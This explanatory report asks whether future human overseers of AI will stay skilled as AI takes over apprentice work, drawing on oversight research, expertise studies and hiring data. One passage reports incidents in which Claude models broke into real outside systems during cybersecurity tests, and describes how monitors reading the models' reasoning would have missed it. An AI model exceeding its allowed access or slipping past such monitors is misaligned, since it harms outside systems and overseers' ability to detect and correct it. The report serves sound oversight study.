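# Will future overseers of AI be skilled enough if AI does the work that trains experts?

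## What does the oversight of AI need human experts for?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not easily check unaided. The term's meaning has changed. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision when training a model, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). By 2022, researchers worried about supervisors' ability as much as their time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the supervision of systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

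Human judgement matters here because developers train models on it. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent and gives it a great deal of knowledge, but does not by itself make it more likely to give true answers than plausible false ones. The usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people grade or compare the model's answers and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. If the raters consistently make the same mistake, the model learns it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the sources of such errors, and asks researchers to work on cases where the model knows more about the subject than the person rating it.

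People also watch over models in use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They add that people must understand enough to see that something has gone wrong before they can intervene usefully. An overseer, or judge, is the person who decides whether an AI system's work is correct and acceptable.

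That decision is getting harder. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a Claude model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later, a successor could complete tasks that take 12 hours, and checking that much work is itself a substantial task. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* names expertise, cost and time as the limits on human evaluation. Some tasks also require knowledge of several specialisms. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks beyond any single expert's ability, where a specialist who cannot identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. The method still needs these specialists, though none of them has to be an expert in every field involved.

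### Where expert judgement enters

Far fewer people can judge a chatbot's advice about insulin than can judge its politeness, so OpenAI asks doctors to review medical responses. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 26 specialties who had reviewed over 700,000 sample responses by June 2026. Researchers turn their comments into rubrics, which are scoring guides that break a good answer into separately marked points. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses such rubrics. In an example on UK AISI's *HealthBench* page, physicians assigned five points for explaining why the patient needs insulin. Software can apply a rubric to any number of answers, so a few doctors' judgements, including any mistakes, can affect the scores of many answers. In January 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* that the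 doctors' feedback had also "directly informed model training".

In the same programme, OpenAI asked physicians to write their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with the models' answers. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated the newest model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above the doctors. Experts are thus already grading work that other experts consider better than their own profession's, although OpenAI still needed physicians to establish that it was better.

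Tests of oversight methods need trusted answers, supplied by people or at least by records. The standard design is sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts supervise a model on questions whose answers experts can check, and the name refers to the model's ability lying between that of the two groups. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a model without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. In the procedure Bowman and colleagues describe, the non-experts work until they are confident in the model, and the experts examine it only after that, to judge whether the confidence was justified. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software, with a user who cannot fully specify or verify a program, and measures success by the remaining gap between non-expert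 and expert supervision.

Sandwiching is meant to make the experts unnecessary. Bowman and colleagues hope for a technique reliable enough to use where no expert exists to check the result. Until then, someone has to know the correct answers. Their first experiment used multiple-choice questions with existing answers instead of live experts, and they concede that this made it harder to say how good the best possible supervision would have been.

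A recent project at Anthropic had the same dependence, with a weaker AI model in the role of the non-expert. The question was how well a weak model can supervise a strong one. The floor was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers, which gives a simple score:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

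Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude-powered agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, although Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Calculating the 97% also required the correct answers, which set the ceiling.

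Among the tasks of oversight, reviewing code and research has grown most in volume. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Human review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic has responded partly with software that looks for errors before or alongside a human reviewer. In a retrospective test, the company found that this automated checker would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is useful, since good engineers had missed those bugs, but somebody else would still have had to find the other two thirds or so.

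Bodkin and colleagues think the amount of work AI produces will overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can approve work this way without understanding it.

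Oversight also needs human experts to find out what happened after something goes wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to their surroundings as a simulation. It changed that account after a fuller analysis, in which investigators read the models' actions and written reasoning, then re-ran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the middle of the record with altered evidence. Only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real meaningfully changed its behaviour; stronger hints did not. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made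 such strong claims about what the models believed based on their own statements.

Software did much of the sifting in this investigation because there were too many transcripts for people to read; the last search covered about 481 million. But the first automated search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which came to light only while staff were assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on that reasoning's description of the environment as simulated. Anthropic has since given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Someone competent still has to judge whether the explanation is right, since the first one in this case was wrong.

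### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea that automation can undermine the people who supervise it is over forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that both tasks draw on abilities the operator had kept up by running the plant by hand.

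Manual skill is the simplest case. An experienced operator changes the level of a process with a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new value. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. This timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may control the process no better than a beginner. The expert also takes over only when something is already wrong, which is when running the plant takes more skill than usual.

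Knowledge also depends on regular use, because people most easily remember what they use often. According to Bainbridge, the knowledge an operator needs to devise a response to an unfamiliar fault develops only through using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. People do not retain classroom theory without practice. The first operators of automated plants had learned on manual ones, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

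Bainbridge thought monitoring was in one respect worse than taking over, although it looks easier. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the system weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot follow its decisions one by one and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to assess the outcome. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The paper's "final irony" is that the most reliable systems, which almost never need a person, may require the greatest spending on training, because the work itself no longer provides any.

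Only part of this applies to AI. *Ironies of Automation* is about control rooms, where operators may have only seconds to respond to a fault, and Bainbridge ended by noting that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Someone reviewing a research result can usually take an afternoon over it. Her points about knowledge still apply, as does the puzzle of how to check a system that is better than its checker. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add a new danger, which is that careless approvals may affect the next model's behaviour, because developers train models on human feedback.

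### Three ways to miss the same bug

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from medical educators. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill, from never-skilling, the failure to acquire it. The relevant cases here are those in which a skill fades because a tool now does the work, or never forms because a tool did the work that would have taught it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and so miss what the machine misses, is a separate problem because it can affect people whose skills are intact.

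A hypothetical engineer reviews AI-written changes to a payments system. She wrote this kind of code by hand for eight years, then stopped three years ago.

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to miss an error she has the skill to catch. Suppose an automated checker passes a code change that rounds a currency amount at the wrong step. The reviewer knows this mistake well and would have caught it if the checker hadn't passed the change. Instead, she skims the change and approves it.

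After lunch the checker is down, and the next change the reviewer reads lets two processes overwrite each other's records under heavy load. Three years ago she would have seen the problem in minutes. Because of deskilling, she now reads the change with full attention for an hour, finds nothing and approves it.

At four o'clock she reviews a change in a programming language that her team adopted last year, and in which AI agents have written every line. She misses a flaw here too, but this time she hasn't lost a skill. She never learned the language, because the agents did the work that would have taught her. This is never-skilling, and it happened despite her seniority. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a similar point about doctors, who can have long general experience and still be close to novices on one particular presentation.

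The company's records show three approved bugs and nothing to tell them apart. To do that, somebody would have to test how well she does with the AI switched off. She catches the rounding error when she doesn't have the checker's verdict. Missing the overwriting error shows a decline only if there is a record of how well she used to do. No such record could exist for the new language, so only comparison with a competent programmer would show what she is missing.

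### The chain of claims

The worry that AI will leave too few people able to oversee it joins several claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. To judge AI's work well, people must be expert in that work.
2. They become expert largely through apprentice work, the simpler productive tasks by which beginners learn a field: reviewing code, drafting documents, searching the literature.
3. AI is absorbing those tasks, so fewer beginners get to do them.
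4. Beginners who still do them use AI, and learn less as a result.
5. Nothing else, whether simulators, deliberate practice or AI tutors, makes up for what is lost.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that ultrasound trainees who learn only with AI assistance may never gain the competence to notice when the AI is wrong. The review adds that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

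Either the loss of junior tasks or weaker learning from those that remain would be enough to cause a shortage of experts. A firm could keep hiring beginners and still fail to teach them good judgment. The other three claims must all be true. If a non-expert with good AI assistance can judge as well as an expert, which is the hope behind sandwiching, a shortage of experts matters much less for oversight. If people can become experts without apprentice work, or something else can replace it, the supply of experts need not shrink.

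The chain is hard to test by looking at oversight today, because engineers and doctors who trained before AI took on this work will be in their jobs for decades. For years, a failure to train their successors would barely show in the quality of review. Deskilling could show up much sooner, since it affects experts who are already working.

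## Must people have done the work themselves to judge it well?

Research on expertise supports the claim that people need many varied cases and trustworthy feedback to learn to judge work, and they usually get both by doing the work. Those who worry about future overseers usually make the slightly different assumption that people learn to judge work by doing it.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick decisions were good. They expected to disagree when they worked together, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they mostly agreed. Both accept that skilled intuition is recognition, meaning that something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. They cite an estimate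 that chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns.

Much of this is tacit knowledge, know-how that people find hard to put into words. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and found the cues they had relied on. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

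Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition like the nurses'. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with the outcome, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn them, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Stock pickers fail the first condition however long they work, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict how it will change. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. One early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients on the ward would develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease himself.

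Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expert judgement exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. Kahneman and Klein also point out that confidence is a poor guide to skill, because people without the skill have intuitions too and can't tell them from skilled ones. They add that expertise varies between tasks within a field. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may do much less well at spotting signs of fraud. It would therefore be a mistake to call an overseer a competent judge of "software" or "medicine" in general.

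### How much does practice explain?

Long experience alone is not enough to make someone a good judge. Baseball scouts watched players for years and still gave too much weight to how a player looked. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that expertise comes from deliberate practice, which means repeating exercises designed to improve a particular part of a performance and getting feedback on them. In 1993 he and his colleagues claimed that differences in practice largely explain why some people eventually become better than others.

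Critics have spent years testing that claim. *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014) reports that practice accounted for about a third of the reliable differences in performance among musicians and among chess players. A broader analysis by Macnamara and colleagues put the share at 26% for games and below 1% for professions, according to *Reproducibility in Psychological Science*. Ericsson and a colleague then reanalyzed the studies from that analysis that met a stricter definition of practice, and got more than 50% after correcting for measurement error. The critics' later review, *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, calls deliberate practice an important predictor of expertise but says it usually explains less than half of the variation.

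The figure for professions is weaker evidence against overseers needing practice than it looks. *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* points out that the "professionals" included insurance sales agents and soccer officials. The percentages also describe differences among people who have nearly all practised. If every surgeon had operated for the same number of hours, hours would explain none of the difference between surgeons, but it wouldn't follow that a person with no hours could operate. The critics do establish that the same training will leave some people much better judges than others.

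### Code review

A beginner on a software team writes a small change, tests it and sends it to a colleague. The colleague comments on particular lines, and the beginner revises them or argues back until the colleague approves. This comes close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied the logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google. The median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and the median change was 24 lines long. The first comments typically arrived in under an hour for small changes and in about five hours for very large ones. Developers in their first year at Google received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving developers.

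The errors that code reviewers find tend to be small and specific, such as a condition that tests the wrong thing, an unusual input that the author forgot, or operations in the wrong order. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) classified 570 review comments at Microsoft, and most of the errors that reviewers pointed out were of this sort. Although 44% of 873 programmers there named finding errors as their main reason for reviewing code, only 14% of the comments concerned errors. Twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked, such as making it easier to read.

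The programmers also learned from code review. All but one of the 17 people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up learning, though the researchers had not planned to ask about it. In the survey, 38% of programmers put knowledge transfer among their top three reasons for doing reviews. Managers wrote of educating junior developers and of "grooming" backups for parts of the code that only one or two people understood. At Google, an early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company had introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. When the researchers asked 44 engineers about a change they had recently put through review, only two said the comments had found a bug. A company that replaces human reviewers with software and counts only the bugs caught will therefore overlook much of what review did for its staff.

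Some of that benefit may already be disappearing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational software company. Of the 322 who compared review now with review before AI wrote much of the code, 62% agreed that it felt less like mentoring and 19% disagreed. Half said it had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. One engineer who used to teach through review comments said, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs". The survey recorded impressions rather than measuring skill, and the results were mixed, with developers almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for understanding their own codebase.

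Reviewers also get slower and less reliable feedback than authors, who know within minutes if their code fails a test. A reviewer who approves a bug may hear about it weeks later, or never. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described how the team merged an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem, and only then noticed that it would have broken the way people usually view their mail.

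Practitioners disagree about whether reviewing AI-written code builds or erodes the skill of reviewing it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) develops a theory from what they have written. One view is that hurried reviews leave people less able to review AI's code later, which makes their next reviews even shallower. But some developers say that reading AI's code has made them better at spotting subtle bugs. Both could be right, because reviewers who rush may lose skill while those with more time gain it.

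### Drafting and searching the literature

A junior lawyer drafting a supply contract usually starts from an old one. She changes the parties, the price and the delivery terms, and a senior colleague sends it back covered in corrections. She has used "goods" in different senses in clauses 2 and 14, referred to a clause that has since moved, and promised to compensate the other side without a limit. The hardest error to see is a missing clause. If the old contract didn't cover late delivery, nothing in the new one will remind a reader to ask about it.

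A junior lawyer who drafts a contract gets quick corrections from a more experienced lawyer, but they only tell her what that lawyer expects a court or an opponent to make of the words. The contract itself is tested only if the parties fall out, perhaps years later, when she may have left the firm. Beginners can get more direct feedback in technical writing. Someone who has written installation instructions can give them to a colleague and watch where the colleague gets stuck.

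Literature search gives beginners the least help in noticing their mistakes, because a search that missed the most important paper looks like one that found it. The beginner chooses search terms, reads hundreds of titles and summaries, decides which studies count, and follows the references. To be corrected, the beginner needs someone who already knows the field to ask why a certain paper is missing. In formal reviews of evidence, two people often screen the same list separately and then argue about the differences, and a beginner can learn from those disagreements.

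The dispute over deliberate practice shows what someone searching the research has to learn to notice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* reports that Macnamara and colleagues' search terms matched more than 9,000 studies, of which they kept 88. It objects that they chose the studies using a looser description of deliberate practice than Ericsson's original definition. Ericsson's side also found two cases in which the same data had entered the analysis twice, through different publications, according to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*. Someone who asks an AI model how much practice matters could be told "under 1%", "a third" or "over half", each with a genuine reference. To choose between them, that person has to know to ask who the subjects were and what counted as practice.

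### Learning to judge without producing

Plenty of skilled judges never make the thing they judge. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on which occupations develop real expertise, and Kahneman and Klein repeat his lists. Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors and photo interpreters did well. So did test pilots and chess masters, who do the thing themselves. Court judges, college admissions officers and stockbrokers did badly in spite of their experience. Whether people produce anything doesn't separate the two lists. Predictable outcomes, enough experience and good feedback come much closer to doing so. (Some livestock judges may of course have raised cattle first.)

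Radiologists, too, usually judge images that somebody else has taken. Trainees learn by reading many scans and comparing each reading with a senior doctor's report or a later biopsy result. So people can learn from labelled cases, but only if they decide on an answer before they see the label, because feedback can only correct a judgment they have already made. Reading scans is the radiologist's work, so a trainee who sees the AI's reading first loses practice at it, even though she still looks at the scans.

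Teaching can shorten the process. After researchers wrote down the neonatal nurses' cues, they confirmed them at a second hospital and built a course for new nurses, which spread widely. The course shows that experts' cues can be put into teachable form, but Kahneman and Klein don't say how many infections its graduates catch, so it's unclear how well the teaching works.

Recognising a good answer is also often easier than finding one. Few people can quickly name the word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*, but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw chess patterns that other grandmasters could not find unaided, though those grandmasters could see that the patterns were sound when someone explained them. Sandwiching similarly relies on non-experts who can't produce the answer but can be helped to recognise it.

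An overseer also has to reject wrong answers that look right, and here people do much worse. In a well-known puzzle that Kahneman and Klein describe, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people first think of 10 cents, which a few seconds of addition would rule out, because the total would then be $1.20. Although all the students tested knew enough arithmetic to check this, about half of those at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

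Bacchelli and Bird's survey gives some support to the idea that doing the work helps. In it, 91% of the programmers said that reviewing unfamiliar files takes longer, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. But people can also get to know a file by reading it. Google's tool for suggesting reviewers favours people who have recently edited or reviewed the files, and developers there have seen many more files than they have edited.

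In some fields, practitioners judge no better than untrained people, so they have no advantage to lose if AI does the work. The political scientist Philip Tetlock compared experts' long-term political forecasts with those of untrained newspaper readers and found that the experts were no more accurate. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because they think such forecasting is impossible. Parts of AI oversight may be similar. A reviewer can learn to judge whether a program adds up an invoice correctly, but may not be able to learn to judge how a new model will behave after two years in use.

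School mathematics offers a more hopeful precedent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. Students could evidently hand over some of the work and still learn. The paper suggests one reason AI might be different, which is that a calculator leaves the student to work out what to calculate, while a language model can do the composing as well. It treats this as a hypothesis with early and limited support.

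Taken literally, then, the claim that people must have done the work to judge it is false. But learners still need cases and feedback, which in software and law have mostly come from junior jobs. Employers accepted the cost of correcting beginners partly because they wanted the code or the contract anyway. If AI produces it instead, somebody has to decide to pay for beginners' practice. It is harder to say whether producing work teaches anything about judging it that reviewing doesn't. A good experiment would give two groups of beginners the same hours and feedback, have one group write code while the other only reviewed it, and then test how well both find hidden errors in new code.

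### Execution and evaluation in 19,265 tasks

Economists have started to distinguish doing from judging when they measure work. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) separates producing a first version of some output (execution) from deciding whether that output is correct and fit for use (evaluation). The distinction doesn't depend on how routine a task is, so complex surgery counts as execution and checking a document against a fixed standard counts as evaluation.

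Gan used a language model to score all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. The average white-collar occupation scored 62. Programmers were towards the execution end, and financial examiners and insurance underwriters towards the evaluation end. To check the scores, four people rated a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing the model's answers. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of their ratings. But the raters differed from one another by 24 points on a typical task, perhaps partly because doing and judging are hard to separate in real jobs, such as when a lawyer chooses between two wordings.

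The measure describes what people do at work. It contains no information about what they learn from it. Gan's model supplies that link as an assumption:

judging skill next period = (1 − decay rate) × judging skill now + gain from execution work done

If this is right, AI that takes over execution also cuts off the supply of future evaluators, but the number of senior evaluators holds steady until the missing beginners would have reached seniority. In Gan's illustration, the number then takes about 21 more years to fall halfway to its eventual level. Gan calls the prediction untested, and his data end in 2025, too early to test it. The scores also don't distinguish junior from senior work within an occupation, so it is a further assumption that beginners do more of the execution.

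Gan would settle the matter by checking whether senior people who did less execution work when they were young have worse judgment. A fall in the number of senior people would prove little, because any drop in hiring eventually causes one.

### How fast do unused skills fade?

The decay rate in that equation applies to people who learned the skill properly. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises two reviews of research on skill decay. Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that unused skills fade faster for mental tasks and tasks requiring accuracy than for physical ones. Reviewing code or a contract is mental work that requires accuracy, so it is among the skills that fade faster. Vlasblom and colleagues (2020) found that in safety-critical professions, retention depended on the original training, later practice or refresher courses, and the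 complexity of the task. If thorough early training makes a skill last, people who learned their trade with less practice may start with less skill and also lose it sooner.

None of this measures how fast people lose skill at reviewing software. In one example, Gan and Gan assume that people lose 10% of their capability in each period without new training. If the period were a year, the payments engineer who stopped writing code three years ago would still have 73% of her old skill, and she would have 35% ten years after stopping. The 10% is only an illustration, and Gan and Gan leave each organisation to measure its own rate.

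## Is AI taking over the work that beginners learn from?

A beginner can miss out on apprentice work because nobody hires her, or because her employer gives the work to AI. A fall in hiring shows up in payroll records within months. When AI takes over a junior programmer's tasks, those records don't change, because the firm still employs her. Economists have therefore learned much more about hiring than about what work junior staff now do.

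### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far language models could take over their tasks. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while cleaning and manual work are not.

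Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, which is the paper's headline figure. The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the firms studied rose by about 6%.

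Firms made the change mostly by not hiring. Young people in jobs exposed to AI left or lost them less often than before. This is worse for the supply of future overseers than layoffs would be, because someone laid off after two years has at least had two years of practice.

How people use AI in an occupation also matters. Anthropic publishes data on whether Claude's users hand tasks over to the model or work on them with it. Using these data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over, and the effect was smaller for older workers. Employment was flat or rising where users mostly work with the model, although this is less clear for young people in newer data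 on Claude's use.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary the economists published with the paper, suggests a reason. AI may be better at applying codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, than at replacing tacit knowledge. Experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. If this explanation is right, employers want what experienced workers learned on the job but are hiring fewer people who could learn it. The evidence about codified knowledge is weak, though. The measure of it relies on how much schooling a job requires, and its link with young people's employment is no longer statistically significant once the economists adjust for the share of college graduates.

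The economists don't claim that AI caused the 19% gap, and some of their results count against that explanation. Exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 percentage points during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The economists attribute 13 of those 30 points to the unwinding of the pandemic boom, which was over by late 2022. If the decline were simply a correction for over-hiring, it should have stopped then, but it continued.

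Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen 18 points behind the least exposed fifth since November 2022. Adjusting for the share of workers with college degrees halves the gap to 9 points, which is only borderline significant. The payroll data can't show why the gap shrinks. The adjustment may be removing part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the sort of knowledge that colleges teach. Or young graduates may be struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the unadjusted gap overstates AI's effect.

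The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the most exposed fifth fell behind by about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In ADP's records, it fell behind by 13 points over the same period. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, though the survey's margin of error there is wide. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Programmers, lawyers and analysts work largely in the sectors where the gaps are similar, so the survey's smaller overall gap is less reassuring about AI oversight than about the economy as a whole.

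Government records show a pattern similar to ADP's. A US Census Bureau working paper compared groups of industries and states. It estimated that early-career employment in the most exposed group was 12% lower ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, according to Silicon Canals.

### Do the firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

If AI is causing the fall in junior hiring, the fall should be largest at the firms that use AI. Economists have tested this in the United States and Denmark and got opposite results.

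*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), the American study, draws on the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025, but these were large and employed about 16% of the people in the sample. Junior employment at adopters and other firms had moved in parallel since 2015. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no such drop. Here too the cause was slower hiring, and juniors already working at the adopters became slightly more likely to be promoted.

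*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. It found the same decline in early-career jobs in several of those occupations, including software development and law, but the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by roughly 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%, by December 2024. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use could account for only 0.14 percentage points of that fall.

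Different definitions of adoption probably explain some of the disagreement. About 43% of the Danish workplaces encouraged chatbots, whereas fewer than 4% of the American firms counted as adopters. A manager who tells staff to try ChatGPT has changed far less than one who hires an engineer to build a language model into the company's daily operations. The Danish records also stop at the end of 2024, when the tasks AI could complete on its own were much shorter than they are now.

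Both pairs of economists also raise the possibility that firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect this because the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, before firms could have automated much. Firms might freeze hiring in anticipation whether or not they had adopted AI, in which case comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss the effect. If firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover, but the people who would have started work in 2023 and 2024 would still have lost those years of practice.

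### Interest rates and remote work

AI is only one of several things that changed for employers at about the same time. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, points out that the US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Two of the papers it covers find that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between the rate rise and the release. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. SIEPR considers an effect of AI more plausible from then on, because the models were better and more firms used them.

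The review also cites an October 2025 study by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which found that employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was fairly stable. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This is good evidence against mass displacement, but we can't learn much from it about beginners. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so their employment can fall sharply without changing the total much.

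Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. According to the New York Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, 5.6% of recent college graduates were unemployed in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019. In Liberty Street Economics' *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), the bank's economists attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Young and unemployed?* reports that younger and older graduates have had similar unemployment rates in jobs that people can't do from home. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, also found evidence for remote work in job adverts. Junior adverts in occupations exposed to AI fell more than senior ones, but the gap opened in 2021–22 and did not widen faster when ChatGPT appeared. How easily people could do a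 job remotely accounted for the gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the same idea on the payroll data and got a different answer. Allowing for remote work reduced the gap between the most and least exposed jobs only from 18 points to 15. They also found that young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They suspect the studies disagree because of differences in their data. The dispute is unresolved, and the two explanations could both be partly right.

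Even if remote work turns out to be the main cause, just as few people would be learning the work that trains expert judges. The New York Fed's economists think employers avoid hiring beginners into scattered teams because beginners are hard to teach from a distance. Bringing teams back to the office could help with that problem, but it would do nothing about the tasks that AI has taken over.

Another post on Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that some firms have reduced hiring because of AI and others have added staff to help them use it, but that firms are adjusting mainly by retraining existing staff. SIEPR notes that online job adverts for software developers have recently grown faster than those for other occupations. These findings don't show whether beginners are getting the new jobs.

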